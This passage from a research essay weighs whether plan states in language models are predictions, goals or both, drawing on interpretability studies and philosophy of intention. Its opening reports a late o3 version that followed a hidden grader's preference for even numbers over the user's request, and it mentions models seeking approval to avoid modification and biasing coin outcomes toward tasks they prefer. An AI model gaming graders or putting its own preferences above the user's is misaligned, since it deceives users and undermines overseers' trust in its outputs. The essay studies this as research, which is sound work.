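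The researchers distinguish reward-seeking from metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. A model may metagame without seeking reward if it works out what a grader wants but still does what the user asked. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, a late version of o3 followed the grader instead. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered "4".

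An internal state can represent the grader's wishes without guiding what the model does, or it can do both. Unlike a forecast of the author's next words, a forecast of what the grader wants affects the output only if the model gives the grader's wishes some weight over the user's.

A forecaster could still produce the same result. In the earlier example, a forecaster knows that an editor accepted a couplet and so predicts the kind of ending the editor likes. If the forecaster learns that the editor's taste has changed from "habit" to "rabbit", the forecast changes too. Reinforcement learning might similarly have turned o3 into a predictor of text that graders approve of. Its predictions would then change with new information about the grader's taste, and more strongly as training continued, without o3 wanting approval. Or training might have changed the Assistant into a character who wants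 to please graders, with the network still predicting what that character does.

The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, such as to avoid modification. Both models have goals, but the second might stop caring about approval once the grader could no longer influence the model.

### Planning before and after post-training

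Before the coin test, there was already some evidence that post-training changes how a model predicts. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The post-trained versions were worse at predicting text from the web, scientific papers and news, as well as conversations similar to those in their training. When Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on the text they had to predict, the post-trained ones still predicted it less well.

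But the post-trained models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text they had written themselves, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also generated 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of a post-trained model's 100 answers to each prompt. The answers repeated long phrases word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to a blueprint.

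One proposed explanation is that a system needs a predictable future to act over many steps. Maya can book a restaurant for Friday because she can count on being there, and a model that always returns to certain phrases can similarly prepare for them. If so, a model may have to lose some of its ability to predict what other people would write in order to become a better agent.

The repeated phrases aren't yet evidence of plans, because a good forecast of one writer with fixed habits would be just as confident and repetitive. Li and colleagues also found that simple probes could read tokens up to three places further ahead more accurately in post-trained models. They attribute this to the text being more predictable, and Hanna and Ameisen distrust such probes for the same reason.

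#### A model's own text and other models' text

*From Simulation to Enaction*, a newer and more detailed comparison, finds that the increased confidence depends heavily on who wrote the text. Five post-trained models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was least uncertain about what came next when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B was about as uncertain when reading its post-trained version's answers as when reading other models' answers.

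This effect also developed in stages in OLMo 3 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more confident about its own text only when it appeared in the Assistant's turn. After DPO, the model was also more confident about its own text when it appeared in the user's turn or without any chat formatting. Nguyen's coin bias appeared at the same stage in a closely related model. The matching timing is suggestive, but it may reflect one developer's training recipe.

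The researchers describe the change as a shift from simulating a character to *enacting* it. An enacting system would treat its states as determining what it writes, and what it writes as affecting what it reads next. This fits the view that a plan state is a goal of the system's own. But a system that only predicts text could also learn that one familiar writer is unusually predictable, and the researchers say they don't know how the models determine that a text is their own.

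#### The same plans in a base model

Nainani and colleagues directly compared plan states in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. The base version solved all 11 of the programming problems on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. The tuned version solved all 24, which means little because the researchers had selected problems it could solve. But the difference between the base version's two scores suggests that it had particular trouble where planning was useful.

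The trouble wasn't always a lack of plans. One problem asks for the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers:

$$T(n) = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

Both versions had a plan state for the "2" in the last bracket. The base version also had one for the minus sign in a wrong formula, $1 + 2(n-1)$, which it then wrote. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the plan for the minus sign, the base version wrote the correct formula.

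In another problem, the model has to arrange some digits into the largest possible number. The tuned version planned to sort them. The base version planned to use "max", which picks the largest item in a list, and had no sorting plan that could replace it. When the researchers suppressed the tuned version's plan to sort, it made the same mistake as the base version.

Instruction tuning therefore seems to refine existing planning by helping the model choose a suitable target and drop alternatives that lead to wrong answers. This looks a little like the commitment that Williams found missing in the couplet. The forecast reading offers a simpler explanation, which is that the tuned model's plans would improve because it is predicting a better author. A base model has to predict programmers of every standard, including those who get the formula wrong, whereas the tuned model predicts an Assistant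 who is good at programming.

None of these studies tests whether a plan state changed from a forecast to a goal. Nainani and colleagues measured what plan states represented and whether they affected the text, both before and after tuning, but these measurements could fit either a forecast or a goal. Højmark and colleagues measured whose wishes a model followed, but didn't identify a plan state. In the coin test, the result is the next word, so the model doesn't need to plan for it.

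Researchers could combine the methods by delaying the coin's result. Suppose the user's message says that the coin rolled under a table and the user is crawling after it. If the post-trained model already has a plan state for "heads", and heads stands for the harmless task and tails for the harmful one, the experimenter can write "tails" into the message and see whether the model has the user flip again. Real users sometimes would, and the base model provides an estimate of how often. If the post-trained model had the user flip again much more often, and suppressing the earlier state removed the difference, that state would be doing more than predicting the coin's result. But it could still be part of a prediction about the user if the model had given the user the Assistant's preferences, because a user who dreaded the harmful task would also want another flip.

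## Theories on which one state is both prediction and goal

On the dual reading, a plan state is both a prediction and a goal. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed such states in animals and people, mostly without language models in mind. They disagree about what makes a state both, so the "rabbit" state in the carrot couplet could qualify under one theory but not another.

### Signals that describe and direct

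When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come to eat. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the call is both a description, "here's food now", and an instruction, roughly "come here and eat". She names such signals after the pushmi-pullyu, the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end.

Her conditions build on her theory of proper functions:

- A representation is directive if it has the function of guiding its users to bring about what it represents. Hens make the call because it has brought chicks to food.
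- A representation is descriptive if something has to be true for its users to succeed by following it. Chicks that follow the call will eat only if there is food beside the hen.

Millikan also assumes that the call leads straight to action. The chick doesn't form a belief that there is food over there, combine it with a desire to eat and conclude that it should go. If the chick could store the information about the food and use it for something else, the call would give it an ordinary belief.

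Millikan thinks such signals are more basic than separate beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes there is an umbrella in the closet has to combine the two by inference before either is any use. The chick doesn't need to make such an inference. Keeping information that has no immediate use, or representing a goal before knowing how to reach it, takes a more advanced mind. Millikan expects that beliefs and desires evolved later, as specialised versions of a state that had served as both.

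Bees are a less clear case. A bee's dance shows other bees where nectar is and sends them to it. But bees ignore a dance that places the nectar where they know there is a large body of water, so they seem to check it against a map of their surroundings. Millikan suggests that the mark for nectar on this map would itself both describe where the nectar is and direct bees to it, provided that they use the mark only for flying there.

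Human intentions may work this way too. Maya's intention to have lunch on Friday gets her to the restaurant, and she also relies on it when she plans around being busy at noon. Millikan argues that if the brain already represents what Maya is definitely going to do, a second copy for planning would be wasteful. She offers this as a hypothesis about the brain, not as a claim about what "intention" means. Unlike the hen's call, which describes where the food is and directs what the chick does, Maya's intention describes and directs the same thing, her lunch.

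Some evidence from brains fits the idea. Certain cells in a monkey's premotor cortex fire both when the monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do so. Millikan also cites work by Marc Jeannerod suggesting that people imagine a movement partly with the brain area they use to perform it, while inhibiting the normal connection to the muscles. Models likewise use Hanna and Ameisen's planning features both for words they read and for words they are about to write. But a monkey that sees another pick up food doesn't usually make the same movement, so a shared mechanism doesn't show that every use of it both describes and directs.

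An "accountant" state that leads a model to write "an" easily meets the descriptive condition, because the machinery that turns "accountant" into "an" works properly only if a noun of that kind is coming. Whether the state also meets the directive condition depends on training. In a base model it does not, because pre-training kept the machinery only for improving predictions of existing text. It could meet the condition in a model that developers have rewarded for its own sentences. Plan states would then have developed in the opposite order from the states of Millikan's animals, starting as pure descriptions and acquiring their directive function later.

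However, a state that gains a directive function could lose its descriptive one. Someone who hopes to reach "accountant" can write "an" as a step towards it without expecting to succeed. To count as a description too, the state has to inform something that treats the ending as settled, as Maya does when she arranges the rest of her Friday.

Some philosophers object that Millikan's general theory of representation, taken strictly, makes *every* representation a pushmi-pullyu. The dual reading would then be true of plan states, but equally true of a belief about an umbrella, so it would explain nothing about planning. Requiring the state to lead straight to action keeps the category smaller, but this requirement is hard to apply to a language model because there is no agreed way to tell whether a chain of features amounts to an inference from a belief and a desire.

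### Besires

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about "besires", supposed states that are both belief and desire. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* says besire theorists hold that some beliefs, especially moral ones, can themselves motivate people and so have both directions of fit. For example, someone who judges that she ought to help a drowning child seems to have an opinion and a motive in a single state.

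One objection is that such a state would have to behave in both of the ways Michael Smith described, fading like a belief when the facts go against it and persisting like a desire. Besire theorists can answer that the belief and the motive concern different things. The belief is that helping is right, and the motive is to help, not to make helping right. Seeing the child still in the water therefore doesn't count against the belief. The hen's call avoids the problem in the same way, since the chick's distance from the food is not evidence that there is no food.

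That answer doesn't work for a plan state. The "rabbit" state represents that the line will end in "rabbit", whether we treat it as a prediction or as a goal. A word that makes this ending unlikely should weaken the prediction but, on Smith's account, leave the goal in place.

Another objection is that the two roles can always be separated. A severely depressed person may still believe that she ought to help but feel no motive to do it. If the belief can survive without the motive, they look like two states that normally occur together. This doesn't quite follow, because the depressed person may have lost a besire (a single state that is both a belief and a desire) and acquired an ordinary belief with the same content. The objection is stronger if something can remove the motive while leaving whatever constituted the belief exactly as it was, because then there were two states from the start.

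Whether one state is both prediction and goal is hard to check in people, but researchers can test it more directly in a language model. Suppose suppressing one component stopped the model from preparing for "rabbit" in the middle of the line, but the model could still correctly identify, at the line break, which word it had been going to use. The prediction and the goal would then be separate. If researchers searched and found no such component, the dual reading would gain only a little support, since two states can overlap heavily in a network's activations. Claude Opus 4.1 can at least keep a concept active while writing a sentence about something else, so a model can represent a word without that word dominating the output.

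### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher Paul Grice noticed in 1971 that it sounds odd to say "I intend to have lunch on Friday, but I might not". A simple explanation is that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Anscombe had already pointed out that people ordinarily express an intention by saying "I am going to", which is also how they make predictions.

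Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* sorts philosophers' views by how closely they relate intention to belief. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya identify an intention with a belief about what one will do. Bratman and Sarah Paul think that a person can intend something without believing that it will happen. Others, including Grice, hold an intermediate view, on which an intention always comes with a belief about what one will do but is a different state. Grice thought that people infer what they will do from what they have willed and what they know about their abilities. Only Velleman and Setiya's position supports treating one state as both prediction and goal. On Grice's, the goal and the prediction based on it would be two states.

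Even for Velleman and Setiya, an intention needs more than a belief that makes itself true. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, shows why with the example of an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep and realises that this belief is keeping him awake, but doesn't intend to lie awake. Holton adds that it would be much more plausible to call the belief an intention if the insomniac had it *because* he wanted to stay awake.

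Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that a person has because they want it to come true, and that represents itself as an expectation of this kind. To explain how an expectation can move someone to act, Velleman adds a general desire to know what one is doing. If Maya expects to walk to a restaurant but wanders into a shoe shop instead, she doesn't know what she is doing. She can avoid this by going to the restaurant, so the desire gives her a motive to do what she expects of herself. In later work, Velleman replaced this desire with an aim that regulates behaviour without the person being conscious of it.

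Maya's desire for lunch leads her to expect that she will go to the restaurant, and her desire to know what she is doing leads her to fulfil that expectation. The insomniac has neither kind of motive for staying awake, since worry keeps him awake.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman excluded cases like the insomniac's in a different way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Setiya explains that Harman first defined intentions as conclusions of practical reasoning, which leaves out things people do spontaneously for no particular reason. Harman later focused on what an intention does once formed, and required a belief that can guide action *through practical thought*. The insomniac's belief doesn't meet this condition because it affects him by making him nervous. Setiya has defended a similar condition.

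### Objections from faith and from stumbling

Some of the strongest objections concern how anyone could arrive at such a belief. Langton's *Intention as Faith* (2004) starts from William James's description of a climber who can escape from a ledge only by a terrible leap. He has no evidence that he can make it, but if he believes he will, his confidence will steady his feet and he will succeed, whereas doubt will make him fall. Langton compares intentions, as Velleman describes them, to this kind of faith.

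Holton illustrates the difficulty with a box containing a square of card whose colour is whatever you believe it to be. It is hard to see how you could form any belief about the colour, because whichever you settled on would be right, and nothing supports red over blue. Even if you managed it, your belief would determine the colour, whereas a belief is supposed to follow the facts. Grice had similarly complained that on such a view a decision is "licensed wishful thinking".

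Harman and Velleman reply that a person may form a belief without evidence if they know that it will be true and that they will have enough evidence once they believe it. Velleman even sees this as part of human freedom, as Holton explains in *Free Will XV*. Before Maya orders, she could correctly say either that she will have the soup or that she will have the salad. Critics answer that a climber whose confidence magically ensured a successful leap would meet the same condition but would still be relying on faith. Setiya proposes a stricter exemption, for people who know how to do what they intend. It covers Maya, who knows how to walk to a restaurant, but not the climber, who has never made a leap like this one.

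Langton also argues that Velleman's theory implies people are wrong about why they act. If you ask someone who put butter in a basket whether their aim was to know what they were doing, they will say no, they wanted butter. Velleman compares this aim to avoiding pain while moving about, which also guides people without their thinking of it. But people would probably agree, on reflection, that they were avoiding pain, whereas Langton thinks they would deny that they were aiming at self-knowledge. The theory therefore implies that they are mistaken about their aim every time they intend something.

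Bratman objects that the general motive applies too widely. If people had a standing motive to do whatever they expect of themselves, they would also have a motive to trip over a step or mispronounce a word whenever they expected to. Velleman's definition doesn't count such an expectation as an intention, because the person doesn't have it out of a desire to trip. But Bratman's objection is to the motive, which the person would still have. A defender could say that a desire not to fall easily outweighs this motive, and that people who expect to trip can satisfy their wish for self-knowledge more comfortably by watching their step and changing the expectation. This reply explains why the motive would be harmless, but it doesn't make it any more plausible that people have it.

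### Whether anything in a model plays the part of the motive

A language model that writes text is in much the same position as the person with the box, because any forecast of its own text comes true in the right proportion once a program samples from that forecast. But the network has no difficulty forming a forecast, since it has to output some probabilities at every token. The important question for Velleman's theory is why it outputs these probabilities when others would have been just as accurate about its own text.

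A base model's predictions come from the documents it learned from. It predicts "rabbit" because of what poets tend to write, whether or not anything favours that ending. Sampling fulfils every prediction, including predictions of mistakes, such as the base Gemma model's plan for a minus sign in a wrong formula. A programmer who expects to make a slip doesn't intend to make it. Sampling thus produces an extreme form of the promiscuity Bratman describes, and it is more like the insomniac's worry than a motive.

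Pre-training pushes a model towards accuracy, which might look like a desire for knowledge. Velleman's theory also requires the model to achieve accuracy by making the text match its predictions, which it could not learn to do in pre-training because the text was fixed.

Post-trained models are better candidates for having states that are both predictions and goals. The models that Li and colleagues studied repeat long phrases with great confidence, as a writer might who wanted to know what was coming next. But the simpler explanation is that rewards for good answers narrowed what the models write, which made them highly confident in their own text.

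The coin test comes closer to Velleman's other motive, the desire for the expectation to come true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the result that led to a harmless task, and sampling from that expectation makes the result come up. So the model seems to form an expectation because something in the system favours the expected result, and the expectation then brings that result about. Grice's phrase about wishful thinking describes this well. Even so, this would be a motive in a thin sense. In *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman distinguishes being influenced by a motive from acting for a reason, which involves responding to something as a justification.

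Velleman's definition also requires that the expectation represent itself as self-fulfilling, and the coin test provides no evidence of that. Researchers could test for this by telling the model that the user's message has already been written in full and that the model is only guessing how the coin landed. An expectation that depends on being able to fulfil itself should then return to about 50%. If the model still favoured heads, the bias would be more like a football fan's optimism about a match whose result the fan can't affect.

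Other objections to the theory help the dual reading. Setiya describes a forgetful person who intends to mail some bills on the way to work but doesn't believe they will. Donald Davidson's example is a man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies, who doesn't know whether the tenth is coming through. Each seems to intend something without believing it will happen. Setiya suggests stating the theory in terms of degrees of confidence, so that forming an intention makes a person more confident than before but not certain. Holton suggests that there may be partial intentions to go with partial beliefs. Partial intentions, unlike full ones, perhaps don't have to be consistent with each other, just as a person can have some confidence in each of two outcomes that exclude each other.

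If Holton is right about partial intentions, Maya can partly intend both lunch and a train journey while she waits to hear from her friend. A state that gives "rabbit" 60% and "habit" 40% could then be an intention too, despite the earlier objection that intentions can't be divided in such proportions. It would still have to meet the other conditions for an intention, because partial beliefs about what a poet will write are divided among the candidates in the same way.

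### Action as a way of making predictions come true

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register. When the sensory input doesn't match the prediction, the brain can revise the prediction, which is perception, or move the body until the input matches, which is action.

*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) applies this idea to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In its account, the motor cortex sends predictions of what the body will feel once it has moved, rather than commands to the muscles. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract muscles to reduce the difference between the predicted position and the actual one, as *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* explains.

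Suppose you reach for a mug 30 cm away. Your brain predicts that your hand is at the mug, which at first is false, and your senses indicate that it hasn't moved. If the brain simply corrected the prediction, your hand would stay where it was. What happens depends on precision, the weight that the brain gives to each side. In the simplest version, the updated estimate is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\pi_p \, m + \pi_s \, s}{\pi_p + \pi_s}$$

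Here $m$ is the predicted position, $s$ is the sensed position, and $\pi_p$ and $\pi_s$ are their precisions. Suppose $m = 30$ cm and $s = 0$ cm. If the prediction has precision 1 and the senses have precision 9, the estimate is 3 cm, so the prediction has little influence. If the precisions are swapped, the estimate is 27 cm, and the large mismatch between the estimate and the senses drives the reflexes until the hand reaches the predicted position.

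So to move, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the body isn't moving yet. *A Duet for one* connects this with the fact that people feel sensations less intensely when they cause them themselves. *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry* suggests that Parkinson's disease could be a failure to reduce this weight, so that the sense of stillness immediately overrides the intention to move.

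This is the most literal version of the dual reading. The same state is a prediction because the brain compares it with the senses, and a goal because the body moves to fulfil it. Some proponents conclude that goals and desires are not essentially different from beliefs and predictions. On their account, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry and therefore expects to press. The robot that shakes hands with a fixed degree of stubbornness works on the same principle.

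### Whether active inference loses the difference

Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that precision is zero-sum, so giving a prediction more weight means giving the evidence against it less. A prediction weighted heavily enough to work as a desire therefore responds too little to evidence to work as a belief. For example, one state can't represent both that your hand is by your side and that you want it to be holding a mug.

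They point out that people keep track of both. When something disturbs a reach in progress, people see the error and correct it as they move, which would be difficult if the brain suspended its perception of the movement until the hand arrived. Cases from psychiatry also support the distinction. Some people with an addiction expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel compelled to take it, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect.

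The brain can weight different predictions differently at the same time. In the speech model from *Active inference and speech motor control*, a prediction about mouth position stays fixed and drives the movement, while the speaker updates predictions about sound by listening. Yon and colleagues accept that belief and desire might be indistinguishable at some levels of the brain, but deny that this could be true at every level.

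*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) discusses a related problem raised by the philosopher Colin Klein. A prediction such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make someone drink only if it survives long periods of thirst without water. But it ought to change once the person learns that the water is contaminated. A defender can add an exception for contaminated water, but would need an almost endless list of exceptions for everything else that might go wrong. If desires are separate from beliefs, the person just stops wanting the water and keeps the same beliefs about thirst.

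Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends the predictive view, replies that desires are predictions about what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. Like beliefs, these predictions concern the consequences of an action, but their high precision also lets them bring those consequences about, as desires do.

Junker and colleagues think the theory has split in two without people noticing. In the older version, which they call optimistic, an agent expects good outcomes and acts to avoid disappointment. In the newer version, the agent compares courses of action and favours those it expects to bring preferred outcomes or reduce its uncertainty. Friston and others often describe the preferred outcomes as just another kind of prior belief, but standard models store them separately from what the agent has learned about its surroundings, and the rules for updating one don't apply to the other.

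Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers to see red. It explores and finds only blue, so it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. An agent that can do this has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. They conclude that active inference can either keep a single kind of state and leave some behaviour unexplained, or explain more by including something very much like desires. The second option preserves active inference as a theory of action, but the theory then no longer supports the view that one state is both prediction and goal, because the prediction of blue and the preference for red are different states.

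### How the conflict changes when a system writes its own text

Plan states avoid part of the conflict because they concern the future. When you start to reach for the mug, your hand isn't there yet, so the prediction that moves it starts out false. The "rabbit" state at the line break concerns a word several tokens ahead, so the absence of "rabbit" so far is no evidence against it. The network can therefore represent the text so far accurately while keeping the plan.

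The conflict returns when a word counts against the plan. In the example of the financial records, a good forecaster who thinks the author chose the forced "a" should lower the odds of "accountant" over "bookkeeper" from 2:1 to 2:5. But the "a" gives no such reason to weaken a goal of reaching "accountant", so a single state can't have the strength that both roles require.

But suppose the state stubbornly stays at 2 to 1 and the program keeps sampling from the model's predictions. The system will then write "accountant" twice as often as "bookkeeper", probably in a phrase like "a qualified accountant". The state is wrong as an estimate of what the author had in mind but exactly right as a prediction of the text, because the system's own output determines the text. Yon and colleagues assume in their objection that a stubborn prediction fails to change with evidence about something it doesn't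 control. In this case, a prediction can be both stubborn and accurate, as long as it is about the system's own writing rather than about an author.

Prediction and goal can also differ when someone else will finish the sentence. An accurate prediction then depends on that person's habits, not on the system's preferences. If the state for "accountant" faded when the model was given this information, that wouldn't refute the dual reading, since people also stop intending something once they learn they can't control it. They can still *wish* for it, as Maya can wish for lunch after the restaurant has burned down. But if a preference for "accountant" outlasted the prediction, the model would be like the agent that expects blue and prefers red.

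The coin test is one way to look for such a separation. A post-trained model could answer, when asked, that a fair coin lands heads half the time, yet continue the user's message with "heads" far more often. This would suggest that its belief about coins is separate from a preference that affects its output. Researchers could also give the model a long record of tosses that nearly all came up tails. If its stated estimate followed the record while its continuations still favored the harmless task, different states would be serving as prediction and goal.

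### What the "rabbit" state would have to do

For the dual reading to hold of the state at the line break of the carrot couplet, each theory requires something different:

| Theory | What would make the state a prediction | What would make it a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushmi-pullyu | Other parts of the network rely on the line ending in "rabbit" | Training kept the machinery because it produced endings like this |
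| Self-fulfilling belief | It represents that the line will end in "rabbit" because of this very state | Something in the system favours that ending, and the system tends to do what it expects of itself |
| Active inference | It is an estimate of how the line will end | It outweighs contrary words, and the system writes words that remove the mismatch |

On Millikan's theory, the missing evidence that the state is a prediction would come from a use of it that doesn't help produce the rhyme. Researchers could let the model finish the couplet in some runs, and in others stop it at the line break and ask how the next line will end. If replacing "rabbit" with "green" in the state at the line break changed both the poem and the answer, the same state would be supplying both. Whether the state is also a goal depends on the model's training history, which measurements at the line break can't reveal.

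Velleman's theory is the hardest to test. Suppose developers gave the Assistant a dislike of rabbits without training it on any poems, and its plan for the couplet changed to "habit". A preference might have changed the expectation, but a system that only forecasts would also predict that an Assistant who dislikes rabbits will avoid them. The coin test solved this problem by using text that the Assistant doesn't write, but that won't work here because Velleman holds that an intention is an expectation about one's *own* action. Evidence would have to come from how the state represents itself, for instance if the state weakened when the text made clear that the second line already existed and the model was only guessing it.

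Active inference sets the weakest condition for a state to be both prediction and goal. If an experimenter started the second line with "Stealing food was a nasty", the state would have to persist and bring the line back to something like "trick for a rabbit". How the model came to have the state and what the model preferred would not matter. Even a base model could meet the condition if it was predicting a poet determined to mention a rabbit, because its prediction would outweigh the contrary words and then come true. On Millikan's theory, the same state would be only a prediction, since pre-training did not select the machinery behind it for the ability to produce an ending.
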